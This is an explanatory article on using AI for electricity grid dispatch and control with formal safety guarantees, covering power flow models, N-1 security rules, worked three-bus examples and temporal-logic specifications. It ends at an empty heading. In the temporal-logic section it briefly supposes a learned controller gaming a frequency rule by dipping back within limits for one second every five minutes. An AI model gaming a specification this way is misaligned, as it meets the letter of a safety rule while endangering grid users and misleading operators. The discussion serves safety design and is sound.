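# AI dispatch and control of electricity grids under formal security constraints

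## What must be controlled on an electricity grid, and where could AI act?

An electricity grid is the network of power stations, lines and substations that delivers electricity to homes, factories and offices. It can store only a little of the energy it carries, so generators have to produce power at almost the moment customers use it. Control-room staff and automatic devices maintain this balance, keep every line and voltage within its limits, and leave enough spare capacity for the grid to withstand the sudden loss of a power station or line.

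Researchers now propose using AI for parts of this work, mostly neural networks that set generator outputs or respond to disturbances. These programs are fast and might run a grid closer to its true limits at lower cost. But a wrong action can black out a region, and a good average score over thousands of simulated hours is weak evidence that no single hour will go badly wrong. Researchers are therefore interested in AI that comes with a mathematical proof, or an independent check on each action, to show that the grid will stay within its limits.

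### The network and its limits

Engineers model a grid as a set of buses joined by lines. A bus is a node, usually part of a substation, where lines, generators and loads connect. Generators feed power into the grid at their buses, and loads, each of which may represent one aluminium smelter or a whole town, draw it out. The high-voltage transmission network moves power in bulk over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution networks deliver it to customers. The dispatch is the set of power levels that an operator assigns to generators, storage and flexible loads for a given period.

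Nearly all of this runs on alternating current, which repeatedly reverses direction, completing 60 cycles per second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. This frequency follows the rotation of the large generators, which all turn in step. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), from the body that sets North American reliability standards, likens each interconnected grid to a single large machine. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the energy stored in the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up. Frequency therefore tracks the balance between supply and demand, and any device on the grid can measure it. Large deviations can damage turbine blades. If frequency drops far enough, automatic relays disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the system, a last resort called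 load shedding.

Voltage control is more local. Engineers express voltage in per unit (pu), a fraction of the nominal value, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats anything below 0.95 pu or above 1.05 pu on a distribution network as a violation. Low voltage damages motors and can end in a collapse, while high voltage can arc across insulation. Grids hold voltage up mostly with reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains the electric and magnetic fields in lines, motors and transformers without doing any net work. When lines are heavily loaded, reactive power travels only short distances (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, *Overview of the North American Electric Power System*), so a city that runs short of it cannot import more from far away.

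The third limit is heat. Current heats a line, which makes the metal expand and the line sag. If the line sags too close to a tree, it can short-circuit. The safe current depends on air temperature and wind, and most lines have one rating for normal use and a higher one for emergencies. Operators reduce the flow on a hot line mainly by changing how much each generator produces, because power spreads over every available path and they can't simply turn it down on one line.

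### How power divides between lines

The simplest useful model of that spreading is the DC approximation. The voltage at each bus rises and falls as a wave, and the timing of that wave relative to a reference bus is the bus's voltage angle, θ. Each line also has a reactance, x, which measures how strongly it opposes alternating current. In per-unit quantities, with angles in radians, the power flowing from bus *i* to bus *j* is

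$$P_{ij} = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{x_{ij}}$$

At every bus, the flows out along the lines must add up to generation minus load. The DC power flow formula describes alternating current, but is called DC because it has the same form as the equation for a direct-current circuit. It ignores voltage magnitude, reactive power and losses, which the full AC equations include.

A hypothetical grid of three buses illustrates the formula. Lines of equal reactance, 0.1 pu, join buses A, B and C in a triangle. Customers at C use 90 megawatts (MW), and a cheap generator at A can supply all of it at $30 per megawatt-hour. Two thirds of the power, 60 MW, flows directly from A to C, and the other 30 MW flows through B. If each line can carry only 50 MW, the direct line is overloaded, even though the two routes have a combined limit of 100 MW. The operator then has to run a more expensive generator at B,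 at $60 per megawatt-hour. With 60 MW from A and 30 MW from B, the direct line carries exactly 50 MW, and the hourly cost rises from $2,700 to $3,600.

The optimal power flow (OPF) problem is to find the cheapest dispatch that satisfies the physics and the limits. This example is small enough to solve by hand. The corrected dispatch would still overload the grid if the line from A to C failed, because all 90 MW would have to reach C over a line rated for 50 MW. Operators guard against this with the N-1 rule, which requires every limit to hold after any single listed component fails.

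### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training software runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. For dispatch, the inputs might be the demand at every bus and the outputs the power level of every generator. Once trained, the network computes an answer with a fixed sequence of arithmetic, so it can be much faster than a solver that searches for the optimum each time.

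A reinforcement learning program, called an agent, learns by trial and error and needs no worked examples. It observes the state of a grid (nearly always a simulated one), takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many trials it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. In current work the policy is typically a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists voltage regulation, frequency control, demand response and energy storage among the uses researchers have tried, and safety constraints and rare but critical contingencies among the obstacles to deployment.

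An agent that maximizes expected reward can still violate security limits. If a designer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a voltage strays more than 0.05 pu from nominal, the agent will learn to avoid most violations, but it may still allow a rare large one if that improves the average. Su and colleagues therefore distinguish methods that only encourage an agent to respect limits, such as penalties, from methods that enforce the limits, for instance by replacing an unsafe action with a safe one before it reaches the grid. They caution that even with enforcement, a constraint that holds in theory may fail in deployment, because simulators differ from real systems and because demand and renewable output are uncertain.

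### Four layers of control

Grid control works in layers, each with its own deadline. The deadline determines whether a person can intervene and how much checking is possible in the time available.

| Layer | Timescale | Who or what acts | Task proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds | Relays and circuit breakers | Detect faults from current and voltage waveforms |
| Frequency and voltage control | Seconds, with follow-up over minutes | Governors, voltage regulators, inverters, control-centre software | Set power injections from measurements |
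| Dispatch | Minutes | Operators with optimisation software | Predict a near-optimal dispatch; relieve overloads |
| Unit commitment and market clearing | Day ahead | System or market operator's solver | Suggest which plants to switch on |

Protection comes first because a short circuit can destroy equipment almost at once. A relay measures current, and often voltage, at one point on the grid and, on its own, signals a circuit breaker to open when the readings look like a fault. *Circuit Breaker Ratings* (Kasztenny and Rostron, 2018) describes relay principles that operate in a few milliseconds. Conventional relays compare measurements with fixed thresholds that engineers chose for the very high fault currents of traditional generators. Solar, wind and battery plants connect through power electronics and often feed smaller, less predictable currents into a fault, so a relay may miss the fault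 or trip when it should not. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) gives this as the reason for trying machine learning, and found 11 studies devoted purely to learned fault detection.

The usual scores for such detectors are of little use to a protection engineer. On a line that is healthy 99.9% of the time, a detector that never trips is 99.9% accurate. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) objects to accuracy and similar scores because they hide the different consequences of a false trip, which disconnects a healthy line, and a missed trip, which leaves a fault connected to the grid. (Protection engineers call the avoidance of false trips "security", a separate concept from N-1 security.) In the paper's tests, missed trips were most consistently associated with high fault resistance,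 the case in which a fault draws little current and learned detectors are supposed to help. *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (2026) notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to whether a detector trained on data from one relay works at another.

Frequency control begins the instant a disturbance occurs and continues for minutes. When a large generator fails, the remaining machines automatically give up some of their rotational energy, and this inertia slows the fall in frequency. Plants connected through power electronics do not supply inertia in this way, though their software can imitate it. Governors, which are devices on individual generators, then raise output in response to the drop, much as cruise control does on a hill. In one event on the western North American grid that NERC reproduces, frequency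 reached its lowest point about ten seconds after the loss. Governors stop the fall and steady the frequency but do not return it to 60 Hz.

That job belongs to automatic generation control, software in the control centre that collects measurements every two to six seconds and sends raise or lower signals to selected plants over the following minutes. It works from a number called the area control error (ACE). Leaving aside small corrections,

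$$\text{ACE} = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B\,(F_A - F_S)$$

where *NI* is the area's net export of power, *F* is frequency, the subscripts stand for actual and scheduled, and *B* is a negative number that sets how much the area must help when frequency is off. In NERC's example, an area has bought 300 MW but is drawing 310 while frequency stands slightly high, at 60.01 Hz, and *B* is −50 MW per tenth of a hertz. The first term comes to −10 MW and the second adds 5, so the ACE is −5 MW and the area ought to generate 5 MW more. Dispatchers supervise this layer and can override it. Nobody supervises the governors second by second.

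A learned frequency controller would take frequency and rotor angle as inputs, adjust power injections, and be rewarded for small deviations and low-cost actions. A learned voltage controller typically adjusts the reactive power of solar and battery inverters. Its standard test is a sunny noon, when rooftop panels push the local voltage above its limit. Su and colleagues also describe learned emergency control, which must act within tens of milliseconds of a disturbance to keep the system stable. No human can check its actions at that speed, and even a computer check has to be very simple, so most of the assurance must be established before the controller is switched on.

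Dispatch is slower. Every few minutes, the operator's software solves some form of the OPF problem for current demand, and plants adjust their output to match. The N-1 requirement multiplies the constraints, because the limits must hold both for the current grid and after each possible loss, so solving takes longer. One proposed remedy is an optimization proxy, a neural network trained to return a near-optimal dispatch without running a solver. AI can also act after an overload, when a reinforcement learning agent shifts generation or reconnects lines within substations to move power off the affected line. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) notes that standard agents of this kind have no hard guarantee against catastrophic actions, and adds a fixed safety layer that filters the actions an agent proposes. A few minutes is enough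 time for such a filter to run a simulation, and often for a person to look at the result.

The day before, the operator decides which plants will run, a step called unit commitment. In many places the same calculation clears the wholesale market by choosing which offers to accept. Large thermal plants take hours to start and must then stay on for a minimum time, so the problem involves many yes-or-no decisions that depend on one another across the day, which can make it hard to solve. The proposed role for AI is modest. A learned model drafts an on-off schedule, and the solver uses it as a warm start, a first solution to improve on.

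*A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment* (2026) reports a significant speed-up from this on a model of the Irish system. The model had a single bus, so no line could overload and the result doesn't show how the method performs under transmission limits. The model also assumed perfect forecasts of demand, wind and sun. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026), which uses a benchmark from the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body, also tests a variant that removes some choices from the solver. When the learned policy gives a plant a very low probability of running in some hour, the procedure fixes that plant as off for that hour. Fixing plants as on raised costs by an average of 1.6% in a pilot on 20 cases, and the final experiments dropped it.

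With a plain warm start, the solver still checks every constraint in its model, so a poor suggestion from the network wastes time and perhaps some money. If the procedure instead fixes some of the network's decisions, the solver cannot correct errors in them. Because the solver can check a plain warm start, day-ahead scheduling is the easiest of the four layers in which to use AI without having to trust it.

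### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general three-part scheme for AI with proven limits. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. This guarantee may be a full proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. Ordinary testing ranks near the bottom of the paper's scale of verifiers because it covers only the cases someone tried.

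The three-bus grid can illustrate all three parts. The world model is the DC formula, with demand at C anywhere from 80 to 95 MW. The specification is that no line carries more than 50 MW. A neural network takes the demand, *D*, as input and sets the output of the generator at B, while A supplies the remainder. To meet the specification, B's output must lie between 2*D* − 150 and 150 − *D*, which is between 40 and 55 MW when demand is 95 MW. The verifier has to prove that the network keeps B's output within these limits for every demand in the range, including untested values.

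Such a proof would be useful but limited. It does not cover a demand of 97 MW, and if a heatwave cuts the safe capacity of the direct line to 45 MW, the line can overheat even though the proof remains valid. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a way to account for such errors. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over *n* steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A dispatch every five minutes makes 105,120 steps a year. The lower bound on the probability of a safe year is then about 90% if the chance of model error per step is one in a million, and about 35% if it is one in a hundred thousand. These are worst-case figures, since a wrong model need not lead to a violation, but they show that even a small chance of error per step can greatly weaken the assurance a proof gives over a year.

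The same paper addresses the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is fair, though an explicit assumption can still be false. Grids are better suited to this kind of modelling than most systems because their physics is well understood and many of their limits are already expressed as numbers.

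Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, made the case for grids specifically. He was then running Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and he published the article in June 2025, weeks after a blackout across Spain and Portugal whose causes were still under investigation. Operators, he argued, do not know precisely how close they are to a blackout, so they keep wide margins, hold fossil-fuel plants in reserve and waste renewable energy. Britain alone spends over £3 billion a year on balancing its grid. AI could forecast better, use batteries better and react to anomalies within milliseconds. (The £3 billion is the whole bill, of course, and the article gives no estimate of how much of it AI would save.)

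He did not think testing could justify putting such a system in charge. Tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible situations, and might miss a case where a transformer overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts solar output. Patches can also create new problems. For example, a rule against shutting down plants when demand is high could block a shutdown that an equipment failure makes necessary. No number of successful trials provides a quantitative guarantee.

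His alternative follows the three-part scheme. Grid experts, with help from AI, turn requirements such as a minimum voltage or a set number of minutes of backup power into equations. An AI system produces a controller for that grid, along with a proof that the controller stays within bounds. A separate proof-checker must accept the proof before anyone deploys the controller. The guarantee holds only while the controller is "deployed in a context that is consistent with the mathematical model", and operators would continuously check that the running grid still matches the model.

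The proof does not cover the heatwave that the tests missed unless the model's builders allowed for that temperature and that loss of sunlight together. It does cover everything inside the stated range, and a monitor can check whether the grid stays within that range. The article reports no trial on a grid, so it is best read as a proposal.

In May 2026, Ammann's revised thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, kept grid balancing among the intended applications but made cybersecurity the first focus. She conceded that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". She suggests instead training a second network as a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies that the grid stays stable. A small trusted program can check a certificate with far less computation than it takes to find one. For automated control, she describes combining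 a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with the guarantee applying to the three together.

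## Can the rules for a secure grid be written as formal specifications?

A safety specification for a grid naturally starts with the written rules that operators already follow. Much of this text can be translated into equations or logical formulas with little loss. The rest depends on terms such as "tolerable" and "reasonably practicable", which someone must replace with numbers before a verifier can use them.

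### What the rules require

North America has separate standards for running the grid and for planning it years ahead. For operations, NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon* requires reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across a wide region, to consider the loss of any single generator, transmission circuit, transformer, shunt device (equipment that adjusts reactive power at a bus) or pole of a high-voltage direct-current link. ReliabilityFirst's *System Operating Limits* (2023) divides the limits into equipment ratings, voltage limits and stability limits. In normal operation, flows should stay within normal ratings. After a single outage, they may rise to the emergency rating, which the equipment can tolerate only for a stated time.

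A coordinator can add double outages to the list, but the test for these is looser. Lines may exceed their ratings as long as the grid does not become unstable, split apart or suffer a cascade, a chain of failures in which each one triggers the next.

For generation, NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard* requires a reserve at least as large as the most severe single contingency, usually the loss of the biggest power station or import link.

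The planning rules cover more kinds of failure. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* include circuit breakers that stick, relays that fail and pairs of circuits that share towers. If two lines fail separately and operators had time to adjust the grid in between, the grid must stay within its limits, though planners may count on disconnecting some customers. If operators did not have time, the double loss is an "extreme event". Planners must simulate the worst of these events and, if the simulation shows a cascade, evaluate ways to reduce its likelihood or its harm, but the standard does not require them to prevent it.

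For most single outages, planners may rely on deliberately disconnecting customers only in limited circumstances, and in the United States never for more than 75 MW. Any such plan also has to go through open meetings with the people affected. In *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards* (2013), FERC, the US energy regulator, described an earlier version of this rule as a blend of quantitative and qualitative parameters. A solver can enforce the 75 MW cap, but the meetings have to take place outside it.

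In the EU, each transmission operator draws up a contingency list under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), known as the System Operation Guideline. The list covers the loss of one element, called an ordinary contingency, and multiple losses with a common cause if an agreed method identifies them as relevant. If any listed contingency would violate the operator's limits even after remedial action, the grid is in an "alert state".

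Britain's rules are in the *National Electricity Transmission System Security and Quality of Supply Standard* (2026) of the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British grid. Losing both circuits on a double-circuit overhead line must never cut off more than 1,500 MW of supply capacity or make generators on the high-voltage grid unstable. In England and Wales, it must also not overload equipment. In Scotland, the overload rule applies only when conditions such as high wind or lightning make a double fault significantly more likely, or when the extra protection costs little.

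| | NERC, operations | EU guideline | British standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single outages | Fixed list of component types | Each operator writes its own list | Fixed list, plus the largest loss of supply or demand |
| Double outages | Coordinator may add some, under a looser test | On the list if they share a cause and the agreed method selects them | Both circuits of a double-circuit line, always |
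| Time to recover | As long as the emergency rating lasts; operators must report some breaches that last over 30 minutes | For frequency in continental Europe, 5 or 15 minutes depending on the deviation | "As soon as reasonably practicable" |

Some of the rules differ arbitrarily, but they are precise enough for a program to apply easily. NERC ignores pairs of circuits that share towers for a mile or less. Under Britain's rules, two circuits in England, Wales or northern Scotland form a double circuit if they share towers for even one span, but in southern Scotland they must share towers for at least two miles.

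### Security as an optimisation problem

Security-constrained optimal power flow (SCOPF) combines the cost of a dispatch with the N-1 rule. Let state 0 be the intact grid and states 1 to *K* the grid after each listed line outage. For each bus *i*, *p* is generation, *d* is demand and *c* is the cost of generation. *L*ₖ is the set of lines still in service in state *k*, and *F* is a line's normal limit. With the DC approximation, the preventive form is

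$$\min_{p,\theta}\ \sum_i c_i\,p_i$$

subject to, for every state *k* = 0, 1, …, *K*,

$$p_i - d_i = \sum_{j:\,(i,j)\in L_k} \frac{\theta_i^k-\theta_j^k}{x_{ij}} \quad \text{for every bus } i$$

$$\left|\frac{\theta_i^k-\theta_j^k}{x_{ij}}\right| \le F_{ij} \quad \text{for every line } (i,j)\in L_k$$

and, at each generator, minimum and maximum output:

$$p_i^{\min}\le p_i\le p_i^{\max}$$

The first constraint is the power balance at each bus, and the second is the line limit. They describe the intact grid when *k* = 0 and the grid with one line missing for each other value of *k*. The voltage angles change with *k* because power takes new paths, but the dispatch *p* stays the same, so it has to be safe after every outage without further action.

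The corrective form allows a new dispatch, *p*ᵏ, after contingency *k*. It has two sets of limits after each outage. Immediately afterwards the generators are still at their original outputs, *p*⁰, and flows must stay within the emergency limits, *E*. Once the generators have moved to *p*ᵏ, flows must be within the normal limits, *F*. The generators can move only so far in the time available:

$$|p_i^k - p_i^0| \le R_i\,T$$

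where *R* is the rate at which a generator can change its output and *T* is how long the emergency rating lasts. NERC's operating rule is close to this form, since it also permits emergency ratings after an outage.

If a contingency removes a generator, the model must also include a rule for how the remaining plants replace its output. The reserve requirement, another linear constraint, is that each generator's output must not exceed the combined spare capacity of all the others. A grid with 10,000 lines has about 100 million line limits if the list of contingencies includes the loss of each individual line, which is why there is interest in learned optimizers.

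### A worked example

Take another triangle of three buses joined by lines of equal reactance. Customers at bus 3 use 150 MW. Bus 1 has a generator that costs $20 per megawatt-hour, and bus 2 has one that costs $50. Line 1–2 can carry 80 MW and the other two lines 160 MW each. The DC formula gives the flows on the intact grid as

$$P_{12}=\tfrac13(p_1-p_2),\qquad P_{13}=\tfrac13(2p_1+p_2),\qquad P_{23}=\tfrac13(p_1+2p_2)$$

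If the operator ignores outages, bus 1 can supply the whole load at a cost of $3,000 an hour. The direct line to bus 3 then carries 100 MW, and the other two lines carry 50 MW each.

The critical contingency is the loss of line 1–3. Everything bus 1 produces must then travel over line 1–2, so the flow on that line equals *p*₁. The cheap dispatch fails because it puts 150 MW on this line, which is rated for 80. The preventive form requires *p*₁ to be at most 80 MW, so bus 2 has to supply the remaining 70. The other two outages do not overload any line at this dispatch. If line 2–3 fails, line 1–3 carries all 150 MW, just under its limit. If line 1–2 fails, each generator supplies bus 3 over its own line.

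Now suppose that line 1–2 has an emergency rating of 110 MW. The corrective form allows bus 1 to produce 110 MW and bus 2 only 40 MW, provided that bus 2 can add 30 MW and bus 1 can drop 30 MW before the emergency rating expires.

| Dispatch | Bus 1 | Bus 2 | Cost per hour | Line 1–2, intact grid | Line 1–2 after losing line 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outages ignored | 150 MW | 0 MW | $3,000 | 50 MW | 150 MW |
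| Preventive N-1 | 80 MW | 70 MW | $5,100 | 3 MW | 80 MW |
| Corrective N-1 | 110 MW | 40 MW | $4,200 | 23 MW | 110 MW, then 80 MW |

Under the preventive dispatch, line 1–2 normally carries about 3 MW of its 80 MW capacity, and the rest is kept free in case line 1–3 fails. Corrective security saves $900 an hour but depends on action after the failure. If line 1–2 has a 15-minute emergency rating, the generator at bus 2 must immediately start raising its output by 2 MW a minute. If the generator is slow or the instruction arrives late, the line overheats. Any proof of corrective security therefore has to cover the controller and the generators as well as the dispatch.

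The example also shows why a single fixed rule is not enough. Once line 1–3 has failed, bus 3 depends entirely on line 2–3, and no dispatch can protect it from a second outage. The British standard therefore sets different limits for different grid conditions. Normally, it allows a group of customers this size to lose at most 20 MW after a single fault, and only through automatic disconnection where suitable arrangements exist. This limit does not apply to the interruptions of up to a minute that some connections permit. If a local line is already out, the standard allows the whole group to lose supply for a limited time. A formal version needs both rules and a variable that records which one applies.

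### Rules about time

SCOPF describes the grid before an outage, just after it and once the grid has settled, but not how the grid moves between these states. Many security rules are about that movement, and temporal logic is a notation for writing them. Signal temporal logic, the version for continuously varying signals, adds two operators to ordinary logic. □ means "at all times" and ◇ means "at some time", with a subscript giving the time window.

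The British voltage rule for lines above 300 kilovolts is an easy case. After a listed fault, the upper limit rises from 1.05 to 1.10 pu for no more than 15 minutes. With time in minutes,

$$\Box\big(\text{fault} \rightarrow \Box_{[0,15]}\,(V\le 1.10)\ \wedge\ \Box_{[15,\infty)}\,(V\le 1.05)\big)$$

In words, whenever a fault occurs, voltage stays below 1.10 pu for the next 15 minutes and below 1.05 pu from then on.

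The EU guideline defines part of its alert state by how long the frequency has been off target. In continental Europe the timers run out when the deviation has exceeded 0.1 Hz continuously for more than 5 minutes, or 0.05 Hz for more than 15. A controller that avoids both has to satisfy

$$\Box\,\Diamond_{[0,5]}\,(|\Delta f|\le 0.1)\ \wedge\ \Box\,\Diamond_{[0,15]}\,(|\Delta f|\le 0.05)$$

The formula reveals a loophole in the original rule. Because the rule says "continuously", a frequency that comes back inside the limit for one second every five minutes satisfies the first half of the formula. A person would recognise that as bad control, but a learned controller rewarded for satisfying the formula might learn to do it.

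Recovery rules leave a similar choice open. After the sudden loss of a generator, operators in North America have 15 minutes to bring the area control error (the measure of an area's imbalance) back to a target value, a period that FERC discussed when it approved an earlier version of the reserve standard. If *a* is the target, the requirement might be

$$\Diamond_{[0,15]}\,(\text{ACE}\ge a) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Diamond_{[0,15]}\,\Box\,(\text{ACE}\ge a)$$

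The second is much harder to prove than the first because it requires the error to stay at the target, not just reach it once.

Damping is how quickly oscillations die away after a disturbance. Under the British standard, the grid is unstable if the swings in a generator's rotor angle or speed after 20 seconds are still more than 15% of their initial size. Let δ be the deviation of the rotor angle from its final value, *A* the initial peak, and time run in seconds from the fault. Then

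$$\Box_{[20,\infty)}\,(|\delta|\le 0.15\,A)$$

Plain signal temporal logic cannot store a measured value such as *A*, so the checking program has to compute it first and insert it as a number.

The same sentence of the standard restates the rule in terms of a time constant, the time an oscillation takes to shrink to about 37% of its size. The grid is unstable if the slowest oscillation has a time constant above 12 seconds. For a single decaying oscillation, the two versions disagree. With a time constant of 12 seconds, 19% of the swing remains after 20 seconds, while the 15% test corresponds to a time constant of about 10.5 seconds. An oscillation with a time constant of 11 seconds therefore fails the 15% test but passes the 12-second test. Real disturbances mix several oscillations, and the faster ones increase the initial peak, which may be why the mismatch causes no trouble in practice.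 Formal verification still requires knowing which test is the rule.

Once a rule is in this form, a program can check it against any simulated or recorded event and compute how close the grid came to breaking it. Each check covers only one event, so it doesn't prove that the grid will obey the rule in others.

### Which failures count?

Every formula so far takes the contingency list as given, but the list depends partly on judgement. NERC's planners study the events they expect to have the most severe effects and record their reasons. They can't study every combination of outages, because a grid with 5,000 components has 5,000 single outages, about 12.5 million pairs, and far more combinations of three.

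Events beyond the list do occur. NERC's *Disturbance Control Performance* (2015) counted 90 between 2006 and 2011 that were larger than the most severe single contingency, with 24 in the worst year. The reserve standard leaves these to other rules. In Australia the list can also change. The *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) from AEMO, the market operator, covers whether to alter or revoke existing "protected events", which are unlikely failures that the operator must still guard against. A proof made for the old list would have to be redone after such a change.

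These rules all forbid cascades, but there is no common definition of a cascade. NERC requires planners to write down their own criteria for identifying one. *LV Planning Criteria 2020* (2023), from the American transmission company ITC Holdings, says that cascades are extremely difficult to simulate accurately, and treats the tripping of three or more further elements as one sign of a cascade. This test is easy to program, but no physical law makes three the right threshold. According to MRO's *ERO Enterprise Joint IROL Activity Report Evaluates Revised Methods for Establishing IROLs*, a review team also found wide variation in how reliability coordinators set the most critical operating limits, those whose breach could bring down the grid across a wide area. The team considered the lack of clarity a reliability risk in itself.

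Discretion is harder to formalize than missing numbers. In special circumstances, Britain's operator may give instructions contrary to the normal criteria "to preserve overall system integrity". The government can also suspend the operator's obligations on grounds of national security. If these clauses are written as exceptions, a specification that permits anything the operator considers necessary rules nothing out. Omitting them is also risky, as in Dalrymple's example of a rule that blocks a necessary shutdown.

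A more workable approach is to leave the judgement to people and give the software their decision as an input. For example, a control-room engineer declares that a storm has made double faults more likely, and the software switches to the stricter contingency list. The proof then holds for whichever contingency list is in use, but it doesn't guarantee that the engineer will choose the right one.

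### How much risk is acceptable?

N-1 security treats every listed contingency alike, whether it happens weekly or once a century, and gives no weight to anything off the list. A probabilistic rule would weigh each failure by its likelihood and its consequences. One version minimises total expected cost,

$$\min_p\ C(p)+\sum_k \pi_k\,D_k(p)$$

where *C* is the cost of the dispatch, πₖ is the probability of contingency *k* in the period and *D*ₖ is the cost of the damage it would do. Another keeps the ordinary objective and puts a cap on the probability of a violation.

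In the three-bus grid, preventive security costs $2,100 an hour more than the cheapest dispatch. Suppose that without it, losing line 1–3 would black out bus 3 for two hours, and that each megawatt-hour not supplied costs customers $10,000, for a total of $3 million. If the line fails about once a year, the expected loss is roughly $340 an hour, so protection isn't worth the cost. In a storm that raises the chance of failure to 1% an hour, the expected loss rises to $30,000 an hour, and protection is worth it. This is the logic behind Britain's bad-weather rule. Unlike N-1, however, this approach requires a failure rate and a value of lost supply, both of which are hard to estimate.

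Britain already uses a probabilistic rule for frequency. The security standard requires steady frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz, and permits brief excursions outside that range if they are infrequent and of tolerable length and size. It leaves the meaning of these words to a separate report, which Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025) traces to a frequency event in August 2019 that affected over a million customers. (Ofgem is the British energy regulator.)

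Under the policy recommended in NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, frequency would fall to 49.2 Hz about once in 23 years and to 48.8 Hz, where automatic load shedding begins, about once in 30 years. If such events arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one fall to 49.2 Hz in a decade is about 35%. The policy covers the loss of any single unit in the balancing market but not every case of simultaneous losses, because the fast-acting reserve needed for that was unavailable and would have been too expensive.

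One part of the policy is a plain physical calculation. The rate at which frequency starts to fall after a sudden loss of power Δ*P* is

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

where *f*₀ is 50 Hz and *E* is the energy stored in the rotating machines that remain, which engineers measure in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s). For a loss of 1,800 MW and a limit of 0.5 Hz per second, *E* must be at least 90 GVA·s. The lost unit takes about 12 with it, so the grid needs 102 beforehand. NESO proposed to lower the minimum from 120 to 102, which it estimated would save £96 million a year. A verifier could check this part easily.

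The probabilities are much less certain. A year earlier, NESO had estimated that frequency would fall to 49.2 Hz once in 29 years. The estimate changed mainly because NESO reviewed its data and concluded that simultaneous losses were more likely than it had assumed. A formal proof that used the earlier figure as its threshold would still have been valid, but the figure would have been wrong about the risk by about a quarter.

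The proposal also divided the industry. Four members of the panel that oversees the standard voted for it and three abstained, and only about a third of the fifteen stakeholders who responded to Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* consultation supported it. According to Ofgem's summary, Bell's independent *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (2026) found that the general approach was sound but that the report lacked detailed validation and used a simplified model of frequency. NESO had hired the consultancy Accenture to test the process but excluded the model's code because validating it would have caused a very significant delay.

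## How accurately can the physics of a grid be modelled?

To check a security rule, a verifier has to use a model to predict the voltages and flows that would result from a dispatch or an outage. The physics of lines and transformers is well known. Most of the error comes from simplifications that engineers make for speed, from wrong data, and from equipment whose behaviour depends on proprietary software.

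### The AC power flow equations

The AC model describes each bus by a voltage magnitude, *V*, and a voltage angle, θ. A line has a reactance *x*, as in the DC formula, and also a resistance *r*, which turns some of the power into heat. Two combinations of these keep the equations short:

$$g=\frac{r}{r^2+x^2},\qquad b=\frac{x}{r^2+x^2}$$

With θᵢⱼ = θᵢ − θⱼ, the real power *P* and reactive power *Q* that enter the line at bus *i* are

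$$P_{ij}=g\,(V_i^2-V_iV_j\cos\theta_{ij})+b\,V_iV_j\sin\theta_{ij}$$

$$Q_{ij}=b\,(V_i^2-V_iV_j\cos\theta_{ij})-g\,V_iV_j\sin\theta_{ij}$$

In the first equation, the sine term is the real power that the angle difference drives from one end of the line to the other. The *g* term is mostly power lost as heat. The total loss is the sum of the power entering at both ends, *g*(*V*ᵢ² + *V*ⱼ² − 2*V*ᵢ*V*ⱼ cos θᵢⱼ). In the second equation, the *b* term depends mainly on the difference between the two voltage magnitudes, so reactive power tends to flow from high voltage to low. The last term corrects for resistance. Fuller versions also include the line's capacitance and transformer settings.

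Real power must balance at every bus, as in the DC model, and so must reactive power. A power flow program solves the balance equations by guessing all the voltages, calculating the mismatch at each bus, and correcting the guess until the mismatch is negligible.

*Voltage-Sensitive Distribution Factors for Contingency Analysis and Topology Optimization* (Titz, Witthaut and colleagues, 2025) lists three assumptions behind the DC approximation: negligible losses, small angle differences and voltages close to their set points. Setting *r* to zero, both voltages to 1 and sin θ to θ reduces the first equation to θᵢⱼ/*x*, and the second disappears.

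The DC formula's omissions can hide an overload on a single line. Suppose a line has *x* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.01 pu, with an angle difference of 0.1 radians, on a scale where 1 pu is 100 MW. The DC formula gives a flow of 100 MW. If the voltage is 1.0 pu at the sending end and 0.95 pu at the receiving end, the AC equations give 99 MW plus 45 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power). Current heats the line whether it carries real or reactive power, so the combined load is √(99² + 45²), or about 109 megavolt-amperes (MVA). A line rated at 105 MVA would pass the DC check but overheat.

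### Why the exact problem is hard

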